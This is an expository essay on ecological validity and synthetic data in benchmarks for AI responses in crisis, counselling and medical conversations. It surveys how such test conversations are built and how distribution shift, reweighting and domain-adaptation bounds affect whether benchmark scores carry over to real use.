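# Ecological validity and synthetic data in benchmarks for high-stakes social conversations

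## What ecological validity means for a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring how a system performs them. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and policymakers rely on those scores. Some benchmarks cover high-stakes social conversations, where a bad reply can seriously harm someone, such as crisis support, counselling, medical advice, and conflicts within a family or between neighbours. Most of the systems tested are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it.

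Ecological validity, as used here, is how closely the people, tasks and conditions of a test match those of the setting about which someone wants to draw a conclusion. The term comes from the psychology of perception, where it first had a narrower meaning. Real high-stakes social conversations are private and risky to collect, and nobody can rerun one to see how a different system would have answered. Most benchmark builders therefore write scripts, pay people to play callers or patients, or have a language model write the user's side. Readers then use a system's score on those conversations to judge how it will perform on its deployment distribution, the mix of users, messages and situations it meets in actual use.

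### Brunswik's two ideas

The psychologist Egon Brunswik studied how people judge things they cannot sense directly. The eye receives a flat image, for example, so the viewer has to infer distance from cues that are not wholly reliable. Brunswik defined a cue's ecological validity as the correlation between the cue and the property it indicates, across the situations in which a person actually lives. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), he gives early figures from Stanford Seidner, who compared how random points in magazine photographs looked with how far away they really were. Height in the picture correlated with distance at about .6, the number of objects lying between two points at about .4, and brightness at about .2. Seidner had only 75 instances from 12 pictures for each cue, and Brunswik expected the numbers to change.

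The idea also applies to conversation. On a crisis line, "I can't do this anymore" is an imperfect cue to suicidal intent, since people also say it about a job. If a benchmark's scriptwriter gives the phrase to every suicidal character and to nobody else, the cue has a validity of 1 within the benchmark, and a system that reacts only to the phrase will get a perfect score.

Brunswik's other idea, representative design, is that an experiment should sample situations as well as people. He complained that psychologists sampled people carefully but hardly sampled situations at all. In studies of how well strangers judge intelligence or personality by sight, one researcher had 63 judges rate 12 people, and another showed 323 judges films of 15 students. Results like these may well hold for new judges, but they are weak evidence about new faces, which are the situations in these studies. Brunswik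 wanted separate margins of error for people and situations, and he suspected that the sampling of situations mattered more, because people resemble one another more than situations do. A benchmark can have the same problem. If it tests thirty models on a thousand conversations, all composed by two writers, it still has a sample of only two writers.

To show that everyday situations could be sampled, Brunswik had an experimenter follow a student for four weeks, stop her at random moments and ask how large the object in front of her was. He analysed 93 of the 174 situations, and her estimates correlated with the measured sizes at about .99. Brunswik said the study took an almost inordinate amount of work. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, reduces the principle to the rule that researchers should generalise only to circumstances they have sampled.

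Hammond, who had studied under Brunswik, records two replies from experimental psychologists: that sampling situations is impossible or impractical, and that many experiments don't need it because they are meant only to show what happens under chosen conditions. Hammond thought the second reply led to an impasse, but it is right for some benchmarks. In a test of whether a model will ever give out a lethal dose, one conversation in which it does so is enough, however odd that conversation is. Situations need to be sampled once somebody reads the score as a rate or a forecast.

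Synthetic cases can satisfy a weaker form of representative design if their makers first measure the population they are imitating. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) explain in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* that when an experimenter crosses every level of one variable with every level of another, all combinations become equally common, the natural links between variables vanish, and some of the resulting cases could not exist. A benchmark that crosses six ages with eight problems and four moods to make 192 simulated callers has the same problems. The paper also describes a remedy from Hammond, who proposed building artificial cases that keep the statistical properties of natural ones: the number of cues, the spread of their values, and their correlations with each other and with the outcome. In one such study, 21 highway engineers judged the safety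 of 40 roads, which the researchers described by ten cues taken from highway department records and measurements on video. To do the same for crisis conversations, benchmark makers need access to real ones for long enough to measure these statistical properties.

### Resemblance to what?

Around the 1970s, psychologists began using "ecological validity" to mean the resemblance of an experiment to life outside the laboratory. Hammond thought this corrupted the term by mixing up Brunswik's two ideas. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits the newer sense to the psychologist Martin Orne and accepts both senses, reasoning that the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment. AI researchers have adopted the newer sense. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the term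 for tasks that resemble messy professional work.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides a benchmark's resemblance to real use into three parts: the content that goes into a model, the task it performs and the context in which the exchange takes place. The researchers changed only the context, sending identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API, the programming connection that most testers use, and through the ordinary chat window. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Adjusting the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. The companies do not reveal exactly which version of a model answers in the chat window, so part of the difference may come from comparing two slightly different models. The benchmarks covered general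 knowledge, reasoning, bias and flattery, but not crisis conversations. Still, someone in distress uses the chat product, and a test of the model alone leaves out whatever the company has added around it.

Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, think the newer sense of "ecological validity" is too vague to use. They found that psychologists apply the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, results and theories, and seldom define it. People who call an experiment artificial rarely say what the natural version would be. Holleman and colleagues trace the dispute to 1899, when Wesley Mills objected that Edward Thorndike's cats could not behave naturally while shut in small boxes, and Thorndike answered that Mills had named no concrete fault in the boxes. They consider "complex" just as vague, since what looks simple to one observer looks complicated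 to another.

Holleman and colleagues study social attention, or where people look when others are present. One team in their field had watched pairs of people bake a cake, found that they seldom looked at each other, and wondered what this implied about "real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues answer that there is no such category of behaviour. Researchers can study attention while people bake a cake, sit in a waiting room or take part in an interview, but they have to specify the situation before anyone can ask whether a result carries over to it. A laboratory can even be the right setting, for example when the question is how children behave in a strange room.

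A benchmark can therefore be valid only for a deployment that someone has described, such as adults texting a British crisis line at night, with a human counsellor able to take over. The same set of conversations might serve that line well and be useless for a companion app popular with fifteen-year-olds. Educational testers reached a similar position by a different route. The professional standards that Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, cites define validity as support for interpreting scores in a proposed use, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says the first step of any validity argument is to write down the inference one wants to draw from the score. Describing the deployment is difficult. Brunswik conceded that his own size study lacked a precisely defined population of situations, and *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* demonstrates that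 different choices of population can lead to different conclusions.

Distribution shift is a difference between two mixes of conversations, either between the benchmark and deployment or between deployment now and deployment later. Statisticians classify these differences formally, but a plain checklist catches many of them. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every benchmark carry a card that answers factual questions: who wrote the examples, whether they contain all the information needed, whether a conversation lasts one turn or many, and whether the model's answer counts as the final decision. A clinic can mark on the card which answers hold for its own patients. When Raman and colleagues filled in a card for a medical test written by physicians, hardly any of the assumptions fully held for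 patients typing their own questions.

### Three kinds of validity on a crisis line

Ecological validity is one of three properties that people fail to distinguish when they call a benchmark good. The other two are construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and predictive validity, which is whether its scores predict results in deployment. A benchmark can have some of these properties and lack others.

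A charity that runs a text-message crisis line wants to know which of several models responds safely to people at risk of suicide. It takes 400 of its own transcripts, with permission, cuts each one just before a counsellor's reply, and has every model write the next message. An LLM judge (a language model that scores responses against a written standard) then rates each message for warmth. The test has high ecological validity for people and messages, because the transcripts come from the line's own texters and include their typos and evasions. But if the charity labels the result "safe crisis response", the test has poor construct validity, because a very warm message can fail to ask whether the person has pills in the house.

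Safety of this sort can't be measured directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 account, in which construct validation is necessary whenever a test is supposed to measure such a quality. The usual evidence is a pattern of correlations. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores should agree with other measures of the same quality, and that agreement should be specific to the quality. If the charity's ratings tracked a general politeness score but were unrelated to clinicians' judgments of risk assessment, the charity would have good reason to think the ratings don't measure safety.

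Suppose the charity instead asks clinicians to write fifty messages, each stating a plan and a time, and to score each reply on whether it asks about means and offers an emergency contact. This test comes much closer to measuring whether replies are safe, but it bears very little resemblance to real conversations on the line, because hardly anyone opens by announcing a plan.

Neither design establishes predictive validity. For that, the charity needs results from service, such as whether the models with higher scores also passed more of the texters in danger to a human counsellor. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) classifies this as criterion validity, the correlation of a score with some outside measure of the thing that matters. The fifty artificial messages might predict that measure well even if the 400 real transcripts predict it badly. A test's resemblance to real conversations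 is a reason to expect it to predict behaviour in them, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Merging resemblance and prediction therefore causes trouble, as when Wang and colleagues define ecological validity by how well a test predicts behaviour in real settings.

Even realistic, well-scored conversations can fail to predict real outcomes, because those outcomes depend on what the person does next. Raman and colleagues call beliefs about that step "outcome assumptions" and argue that no benchmark can test them, since the evidence lies outside the conversation. They cite an Oxford trial of medical chatbots in which the models identified 95% of conditions on their own but only 34% when members of the public used them.

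### How often benchmark builders check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how the field handles these questions. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 experts sorted the 522 papers by hand, kept 445 that introduced a benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

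Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Evidence that the benchmark measured what it named appeared in 53.4% of papers, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Brunswik's complaint about situations would still apply, because only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks, while 39.3% relied wholly or partly on whatever data was available.

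The figures for resemblance to real use are lower still. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% consisted entirely of constructed tasks, such as questions about fictional conversations. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement beyond chance averaged .52, where 1 is perfect. The review covers only conference papers on text and images, so it misses audio benchmarks, many benchmarks that companies release themselves, and those in specialist journals, where some of the clinical work appears. It does not treat crisis or counselling tests separately. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 43.3% included new items written by hand, 42.6% reused items from earlier benchmarks and 31.2% included items generated by an LLM. Elsewhere, the review reports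 that 47.5% used synthetic examples to enlarge a benchmark.

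## How benchmark conversations are made and what each method gives up

Researchers usually sort conversation datasets by who is talking or by how real the conversation is. *AROMA* (2026), a study of the roles AI takes in emotional support, labels them human–human, human–AI or AI–AI. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026), a survey of language models in mental health, labels them real-world, semi-real or synthetic. These labels are coarse, and human–human, for example, covers both two crowdworkers acting out a bereavement and a widow talking to her therapist. To judge how closely a test conversation resembles deployment, a reader needs to know who wrote the user's words, what they knew about the exercise, and what they had at stake in the answer.

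Benchmark builders rely mainly on seven methods, which differ in their practical strengths as follows.

| Method | Writer of the user's words | Cost and privacy | Control and repeatability | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written script | Clinician, researcher or template | Cheap in small numbers; no private data | Full control; same words every time | Whatever the writer thinks of |
| Crowdsourced role-play | Paid worker | Moderate cost; some risk if workers draw on their own lives | Instructions set the topic; the record is fixed | Possible to assign, hard to act well |
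| Wizard of Oz | Recruited user, answered by a hidden person | Expensive; raises problems of deception | Task is controlled; each session differs | Few, because samples are small |
| Forum questions | Person with a real problem | Cheap; public, but posters may be identifiable | Fixed record; follow-ups answer somebody else | Only what people will post in public |
| LLM-written dialogue | Language model | Very cheap; no client to expose | Full control; fixed once saved | Any case, in the model's version of it |
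| Live user simulator | Language model, turn by turn | Cheap; no client to expose | Character is fixed; wording varies between runs | Any character the designers specify |
| Consented real conversation | Client, patient or caller | Expensive; high privacy risk | Fixed record that nobody can rerun | At their natural frequency, minus people who refuse |

### Scripts and paid role-play

A clinician or researcher who scripts a benchmark knows what the test is for, often knows the right answer, and has nothing at stake in the reply. The advantages of a script are that every model receives the same words, nobody in distress has to take part, and the writer can include a danger that a real service might see once a year. But the messages are fixed in advance, so if a model asks whether the caller is alone, the next message may be about something else.

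Scripts that a program assembles from templates can be even stranger. In one restaurant-booking dataset, the customer changes the party size, city and cuisine in three requests that all begin "instead could it be", so a table for eight in Rome becomes a table for six in Bombay. The example comes from *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020), an early argument against artificial test conversations. The paper covers systems that let people do a practical task in ordinary language, such as booking a flight or searching a database.

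In the ideal procedure de Vries and colleagues describe, researchers first identify people who would be better off with a language interface than with their existing tools. They record those people doing the task while a hidden person plays the machine, then train a model on the recordings. Finally, people from the same group use the model and say how satisfied they are. Most academic work departed from this procedure in at least one of five ways: a program generated the language, the task had no use outside the study, the participants would never need the product, a script or prompt steered them, or the interface allowed only one question.

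In MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations about booking hotels, restaurants and other services, participants playing the customer worked from written instructions, and this steering influenced how they phrased their requests. One participant read that the hotel "should be in the type of hotel" and typed "it should be in a type of hotel". Another, whose instructions specified Chinese food in the south, wrote "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". De Vries and colleagues think most people would have said "Chinese restaurant" or "Chinese food".

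The instructions also fixed the order of events. They included a fallback, such as booking two nights if three were unavailable, so no search for a hotel or restaurant took more than two attempts. Participants completed each booking before starting the next and could not reconsider the restaurant after seeing the train times. De Vries and colleagues expect models trained on these conversations to have trouble when a customer does something the scripts left out.

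The same thing could easily happen in a benchmark about distress, where a worker whose instructions contain the word "hopeless" is likely to type it.

The choice of participants matters too. For a large dataset of questions about photographs, researchers asked sighted crowdworkers to "stump" a smart robot, although one purpose of the work was to help blind people. A later project, VizWiz, collected photographs and questions from blind people. Their questions nearly always began with "what", were sometimes incomplete, and in 21% of cases required the system to read text. Many couldn't be answered because the photographs were too poor. Models of the time performed poorly on VizWiz, especially on questions that required reading text. Because the two datasets differ in their images as well as their questions, we can't tell from comparing them how much of the difficulty came from the wording.

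De Vries and colleagues recommend collecting realistic test data first, because testing needs far fewer examples than training. They accept artificial tasks for trying out new ideas but advise against chasing small improvements on them. They support their argument with illustrative examples and did not measure how much any of the five departures changes a system's results in use. They also left social chatbots out of their scope, so applying the argument to emotional support is a plausible extrapolation.

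EmpatheticDialogues, a well-known crowdsourced dataset of emotional conversations, was released by Hannah Rashkin and colleagues in 2019. It consists of short exchanges between paired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. One worker described a time they had felt a given emotion, and the other replied. The story may well be true, but the feeling is in the past, the listener is a stranger doing a paid task, and nothing in the speaker's life depends on the reply.

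In ESConv (2021), one worker plays a person seeking help and another plays a supporter. *ChatCounselor* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that this line of work follows a theory of helping skills from counselling and is meant to reduce everyday distress. ESConv is therefore a reasonable source for a benchmark about a bad week at work, but a weak one for a benchmark about suicidal crises. The model that wrote the conversations in SocialSim, a dataset listed in *AROMA*, was given ESConv dialogues to imitate, so any habits of the original workers could pass into the synthetic data.

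Some researchers hire professionals to play the counsellor. Inaba, Ukiyo and Takamizo (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Used to Provide Psychological Counselling?*, recorded role-play with expert counsellors, then had other counsellors rate GPT-4's replies and the human ones in the same contexts. The raters found GPT-4's replies competitive with the human ones. The counsellors in such a dataset show real skill, but the clients are acting, so they have less reason to take offence, hide something or leave.

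### A hidden person playing the machine

De Vries and colleagues recommend collecting data through a Wizard-of-Oz study. The user types to what appears to be a machine, but a hidden person, the "wizard", works out what the user wants and does it. Users choose their own words and, in a good study, bring their own task. Researchers use this setup because people adjust their language to their listener and may not address a machine as they would a person.

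The method is slow, and most of the carefully made older collections contain only tens to hundreds of utterances. By 2020, de Vries and colleagues doubted that users would believe they were talking to a machine if it took as long to answer as a human wizard does, so they did not insist on the deception. In conversations about distress, the deception is also an ethical problem because a person in trouble would unknowingly be confiding in a human stranger.

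Researchers have much less need for a wizard now that they can use working chatbots. One dataset in *AROMA* contains 185 conversations in which recruited users talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4 about changing their behaviour and rated each of its turns for helpfulness. The users knew they were talking to a machine, and no human was secretly writing its replies. But they were volunteers in a study, and a conversation about changing habits is much less dangerous than a call to a crisis line.

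To test a new system on the fifth turn of any recorded conversation, researchers usually show it the first four turns as they originally happened. De Vries and colleagues object that this hides the errors the system would have made in those turns. A system may make a mistake that no human wizard would make, so the recording won't include a user's reaction to it. They conclude that only live users can reveal whether a system recovers from its mistakes.

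### Questions from forums

Forum posts come from people with real problems who care about the answer. *THREADMED-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit community where verified medical professionals reply to the public. Munnangi and Savage started with about 1.8 million posts from January 2015 to June 2023 and kept the 9,741 threads in which the original poster asked at least two follow-up questions and only verified professionals answered.

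The professionals had answered only 58.1% of the questions in those threads. Munnangi and Savage needed a physician's reply to mark each model against, so they built their main benchmark from the 2,437 threads in which every question had an answer. As a result, the benchmark overrepresents conversations that went smoothly. The follow-ups that physicians ignored may have been repetitive, confused, hostile or hard to answer, and a deployed system has to respond to all of these.

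Replaying the threads creates the mismatch that de Vries and colleagues warned about. A patient's second message was a response to a physician, but in the test it follows whatever the model said. Suppose the physician asked about a rash and the patient wrote back that it doesn't itch. A model that never mentioned a rash then has to interpret that reply. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, gave fully correct answers 41.2% of the time, and across the models the rate of wrong answers roughly tripled by the third question. Munnangi and Savage also ran a version in which the physicians' real answers replaced the model's earlier ones, to separate the effect of a model's own earlier answers from the difficulty of the later questions. The follow-ups fit again in that version, but it doesn't test how a model handles its own mistakes.

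Forums also underrepresent some people. Posters can wait for a reply and know that strangers will read their messages, so someone who is overdosing, or whose partner reads their phone, is less likely to post. Old public posts may also be in the training data of the models being tested, which would make the questions easier for those models to answer.

### Conversations written by language models

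A language model can write both sides of a conversation at almost no cost. Cactus, for example, consists of cognitive behavioural therapy sessions between a simulated therapist and a simulated client. Other datasets begin with human material. For SmileChat, according to *Interactive Agents* (2024), ChatGPT rewrote single exchanges as longer dialogues. A person may have written the opening problem, but ChatGPT wrote the later turns, so they don't show whether a person would have accepted the advice, misunderstood it or resented it.

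*Interactive Agents* presents model-to-model counselling as a way to protect privacy. This is a solid advantage, because a simulated conversation has no client to expose unless someone has put real case notes into the instructions. Designers can also generate as many examples of a rare situation as they want, but these may not resemble the real situation, because the model writes them from what it learned in training.

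Designers can match some features of the synthetic set to a real population. For *MentalChat16K*, Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write 9,775 pairs of client questions and counsellor answers on 33 topics. They set the share of each topic to match CounselChat, a website where members of the public ask licensed therapists questions. This is a small step towards Hammond's remedy of statistically matched artificial cases. It matches how often anxiety or family conflict comes up, but not how severe the problem is, who has it, or how these features vary together. The team reviewed a random sample of 100 pairs, about 1% of the total, for counselling style and suitable guidance.

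A live user simulator is more flexible than a script because it responds to what the tested model has just written. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) chose one for *VERA-MH*, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, for this reason and because paying people to role-play is expensive and raises ethical questions. Clinicians made 30% of the 100 simulated characters high-risk, so the test includes many cases that are rare in ordinary use. The designers then assigned the other traits at random and independently of one another, so the set lacks the natural links between traits that Dhami and colleagues warned about losing.

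### Real conversations with consent

Few evaluations use conversations from actual care. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found data from care settings in 5% of studies. The people in these conversations had a real problem and a stake in the reply, which no other method offers in a clinical setting. But the data have faults, and two datasets show how much a conversation can change between the session and publication.

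The first is the other half of MentalChat16K, for which Xu and colleagues obtained 378 transcripts from a clinical trial of problem-solving therapy for people caring for hospice patients. The carers agreed to take part and received a $50 gift card for completing the programme. Of the 421 who gave details about themselves, 415 were women, and 366 of those women were white. Xu and colleagues say this skew matches wider patterns in hospice care and in who joins research, but volunteering for research is one way a consented sample differs from the users of a chatbot.

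The team couldn't send the transcripts to a commercial model because of privacy rules, so they used Mistral-7B, a small model they could run on their own machines. It turned each page of a transcript into a single exchange between carer and coach. The team discarded very short results, removed names and other identifying details by hand, and released 6,338 exchanges, which are Mistral's paraphrases of what people said.

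For the second dataset, Psych8k, Liu and colleagues collected 260 hour-long recordings from accredited counsellors. They considered the raw transcripts too fragmented to learn from, with many rounds containing only vocal noises. They used GPT-4 to divide the transcripts into sections of ten rounds and condense each section into one client message and one reply, both longer than 50 words. In their published example, the therapist of a woman who has lost a baby learns of her guilt, her earlier depression and her mother's treatment by asking about them one at a time. In the condensed version, she volunteers all of this in one message, so a model tested on that message doesn't have to draw out any of the information itself.

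The researchers also told GPT-4 to leave out any words that would trigger OpenAI's content policy. In counselling, these could well include words about suicide, self-harm or sexual abuse. If so, the processing removed the signs of danger that are most important in a safety benchmark, and a reader of the finished dataset couldn't tell where they had been removed.

Even in an untouched transcript, people who knew they were being recorded may have held back, for instance about violence at home or illegal drugs, and the professional may have followed the manual more closely than usual. The effect is probably stronger in HOPE, a set of counselling sessions that researchers transcribed from public YouTube videos. Real chatbot logs avoid the problem of a human listener, but logs that users chose to share leave out whatever those users preferred to keep private.

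Naturalistic data also become outdated. The r/AskDocs threads end in June 2023, and both chatbots and how people use them have changed a great deal since then. Transcripts of human counselling have a more basic limitation, which is that the client is talking to a person. If people adjust their language to the listener, what a client sincerely tells a therapist is still imperfect evidence of what the same client would type to a chatbot.

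### What current benchmarks are made of

Most prominent benchmarks combine several of these methods. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with a physician-written list of criteria for grading the answer. OpenAI produced the conversations by generating them synthetically and by having people deliberately try to make models fail. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that 610 of them, or 12.2%, concern mental health. Clinicians checked this in two blinded rounds, but a conversation can be about mental health without sounding like one a real patient would have. Three LLM judges ranked 20 models in nearly the same order, which is evidence that the scoring is consistent, but not that the conversations are realistic.

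*CounselBench*, built with 100 mental health professionals, includes 2,000 expert evaluations of answers to patients' questions from CounselChat. It also has a smaller set of questions that professionals wrote to provoke particular faults. The CounselChat questions come from real people, but each exchange is only one turn long. The questions written by professionals are useful for finding weaknesses, though they can't be used to estimate how often those weaknesses would appear.

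*Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduces the therapy-session benchmark CareBench-CBT. The paper criticises earlier benchmarks for using synthetic or poorly validated data and for reducing counselling to single questions. CareBench-CBT contains thousands of expert-curated items and multi-turn dialogues described as realistic, but the abstract does not give the source of the dialogues. Expert curation is a good reason to trust the clinical content but weaker evidence that the client's language is realistic, since an expert can approve a conversation that no client would have. One result suggests that wording matters, because models that scored highly on public questions did worse after experts rephrased them.

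Badawi and colleagues describe MentalBench-100k differently in different versions of their paper. The abstract on the conference's web page refers to "10,000 authentic single-session therapeutic conversations", while the abstract in the paper itself and the October 2025 preprint refer to "one-turn conversations" from "three real scenarios datasets". Those datasets are Psych8k, the hospice half of MentalChat16K, and CounselChat. "Authentic" fairly describes the encounters behind the benchmark, but in the first two datasets a language model wrote the sentences and reduced many turns to one.

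Badawi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the text has been through an AI system. They call it a small portion in their ethics statement, but it appears to be more than half. CounselChat has about 3,600 questions and answers, according to Xu and colleagues, so even if all of them went into the benchmark, about 6,400 of the 10,000 conversations would still have a model's wording. Badawi and colleagues also describe the MentalChat16K material as conversations between clinicians and young people, whereas Xu and colleagues, who made the dataset, say the conversations were with carers of hospice patients.

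The rewriting also affects the comparison with human counsellors. Each conversation in MentalBench-100k comes with one "human" response and nine from current models. For the material from Psych8k and MentalChat16K, the "human" response is a summary by GPT-4 or Mistral of what a counsellor said over several turns. A model that outscores this summary does not necessarily match the counsellor.

*Beyond Idealized Patients* (Li, Jie and colleagues, 2026) is more open about mixing real and role-played dialogues. Its benchmark, CPB-Bench, has 692 medical dialogues in which a patient contradicts themselves, states something false, proposes their own diagnosis or resists care. GPT-4o searched four existing datasets for candidates, and human annotators decided which to keep. The 595 Chinese dialogues come from real consultations on two online health services, while the 97 English ones are all role-played.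 If a model did worse in English, the benchmark couldn't show whether the language or the role-play was responsible.

CPB-Bench also shows why researchers add synthetic cases to natural ones. Only 65 of its dialogues contain a false medical claim, and GPT-4 mishandled four of them. In one, an English patient reports a dangerous blood sugar of 800 but believes it is under control. Li and colleagues had a model rewrite this kind of exchange around 50 other abnormal values, and GPT-4 failed to challenge the patient in 31 of them. The natural dialogues had too few such cases to expose this weakness. But the model was told to keep the patient's remark about control wherever possible, so the 50 cases vary the number much more than the patient. They show that GPT-4 often fails to challenge a dangerous value when a patient sounds confident, but not how often patients report one.

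## When a benchmark score carries over to deployment

A benchmark score is an average over the conversations its creators chose. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives three conditions that, in statistical theory, are sufficient for that average to estimate how a system will do on new conversations: the test items had no influence on the model, they are independent random draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. Even then, the estimate holds only for that population. Applying the score to a crisis line also requires assuming that the differences between the benchmark's messages and the messages people send to the line don't change how often the system fails.

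### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by what changes and what stays the same. Let x be a message and y the correct judgment about it, such as whether the sender is at risk of suicide. P(x) is how often each message occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability that someone who sends message x is at risk. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) sets out the usual three types and a fourth category for all other shifts.

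In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, a benchmark might contain mostly messages like "I want to kill myself", while real texters more often write "everyone would be fine without me". Each message means the same thing in both places, but its frequency differs.

In label shift, the share of people at risk changes, but the way people in each group write stays the same. Suppose half the people in a benchmark are suicidal, compared with one in twenty on a real crisis line. If a detector catches 90% of people at risk and wrongly flags 10% of the others, nine in ten of its alarms will be correct on the benchmark, but only about one in three will be correct on the real line.

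Concept shift occurs when the same message calls for different judgments in different settings. "I've counted out all my pills" is probably good news on a medication-reminder service and may be an emergency on a crisis line. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest type of shift, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the link between messages and judgments. Collecting more messages can reveal it only if someone also finds out what the senders meant.

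### Reweighting a benchmark

If the benchmark and deployment differ only in their mix of messages, importance weighting can correct the score. It weights each benchmark item by its frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the benchmark, so messages that are underrepresented in the benchmark count for more.

The numbers in this example are invented. A benchmark has 1,000 crisis messages, of which 80% are explicit and 20% indirect. On the real crisis line, 10% are explicit and 90% indirect. The system fails on 2% of explicit messages and 15% of indirect ones, both in the benchmark and on the real line.

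| Kind of message | Benchmark items | Failures | Share in deployment | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 800 | 16 | 10% | 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125 | 2 |
| Indirect | 200 | 30 | 90% | 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 | 135 |
| Total | 1,000 | 46 | 100% | | 137 |

The system's failure rate is 4.6% on the benchmark and 13.7% in deployment, even though its failure rate for each kind of message is the same in both. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies this as sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same and only their proportions change. Weighting the benchmark results by the proportions in deployment gives the correct rate of 13.7%.

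But reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because 200 of the items now supply nearly all the information. The usual measure of this loss is Leslie Kish's effective sample size. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) explains that it equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after the weights are scaled to add up to 1. For the invented benchmark this is about 246, so the weighted score is roughly as precise as a plain average over 246 conversations from the line. Its 95% margin runs from about 9% to 18%, whereas 1,000 real conversations would give about 12% to 16%.

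Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcomes, as *balance* (2023), a guide to software for correcting survey samples, points out. Here they are related, because the system fails most on the heavily weighted messages. Calculating the variance directly gives an effective sample size of about 229.

The correction requires knowing the real mix of messages, which means looking at real conversations. It also requires the failure rate within each category to be the same in the benchmark and in deployment. The benchmark alone can't establish either. If its indirect messages are all polite hints, while real texters also send jokes and song lyrics, the 15% figure will be wrong for the line. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* gives examples of how covariate shift can break down when information is lost, and sorting messages into two bins loses a lot of information.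 Finer categories help, but each contains fewer items.

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) describes a way to avoid sorting by hand. The method fits one statistical model to the prompts in an existing benchmark and another to a new set of prompts, then weights each old prompt by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the simpler recommendation of publishing a score for each task, so that users can weight the scores to match their own mix of tasks. For MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects, the paper recommends weighting subjects by how often people ask about them and also reporting results for the worst tenth of subjects, because an average hides them.

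Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of message that the benchmark lacks, because calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. Suppose that 5% of messages on the invented line come from people worried about a friend, and the benchmark has none. The system might handle all of these messages well or fail on every one, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 18%. A larger benchmark of the same kind would not narrow this range. Psych8k's content filtering may have left such a gap.

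### A bound on the error in deployment

Importance weighting assumes that the correct judgment about each message is the same in both places. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did without this assumption. They studied classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, trained in a "source" domain and used in a "target" domain. With the benchmark as source and deployment as target, their result is that, with high probability:

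deployment error ≤ benchmark error + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ

The divergence is one of several measures of how far apart two datasets are. Any two classifiers of the type under study, such as those that add up scores for individual words, will disagree on some percentage of benchmark messages and some percentage of deployment messages. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two percentages for any pair of classifiers. The sampling term accounts for estimating the divergence from a limited number of messages, and it grows with the complexity of the classifiers.

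The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of benchmark error and deployment error that any single classifier of this type could achieve. Concept shift makes λ large, because a classifier that reads the pill message correctly on the reminder service will misread it on the crisis line. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that reducing the divergence may therefore not be enough. Even benchmark messages that are indistinguishable from real ones are of little use if the scoring standard is wrong for the service.

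The bound is far too loose to certify a system. Suppose each failure in the invented example is a wrong yes-or-no answer. Two classifiers that agree on every explicit message and disagree on every indirect one would disagree on 20% of the benchmark and 90% of deployment, so half the divergence is 70 percentage points. The bound on the error is then at least 74.6%, while the true error is 13.7%. The bound is so high because it has to hold for every classifier of the type, including the worst.

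The sampling term and λ add further problems. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, using classifiers based on 1,600 words and short phrases and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each type of product. With 5,000 reviews and 95% confidence, the sampling term in their theorem is nearly 10, although an error rate can't exceed 1. They left this term out of their plots and warned that the curves were not numerical estimates of the true error. Estimating λ requires labelled examples from the target, and anyone with enough of those could measure the error directly.

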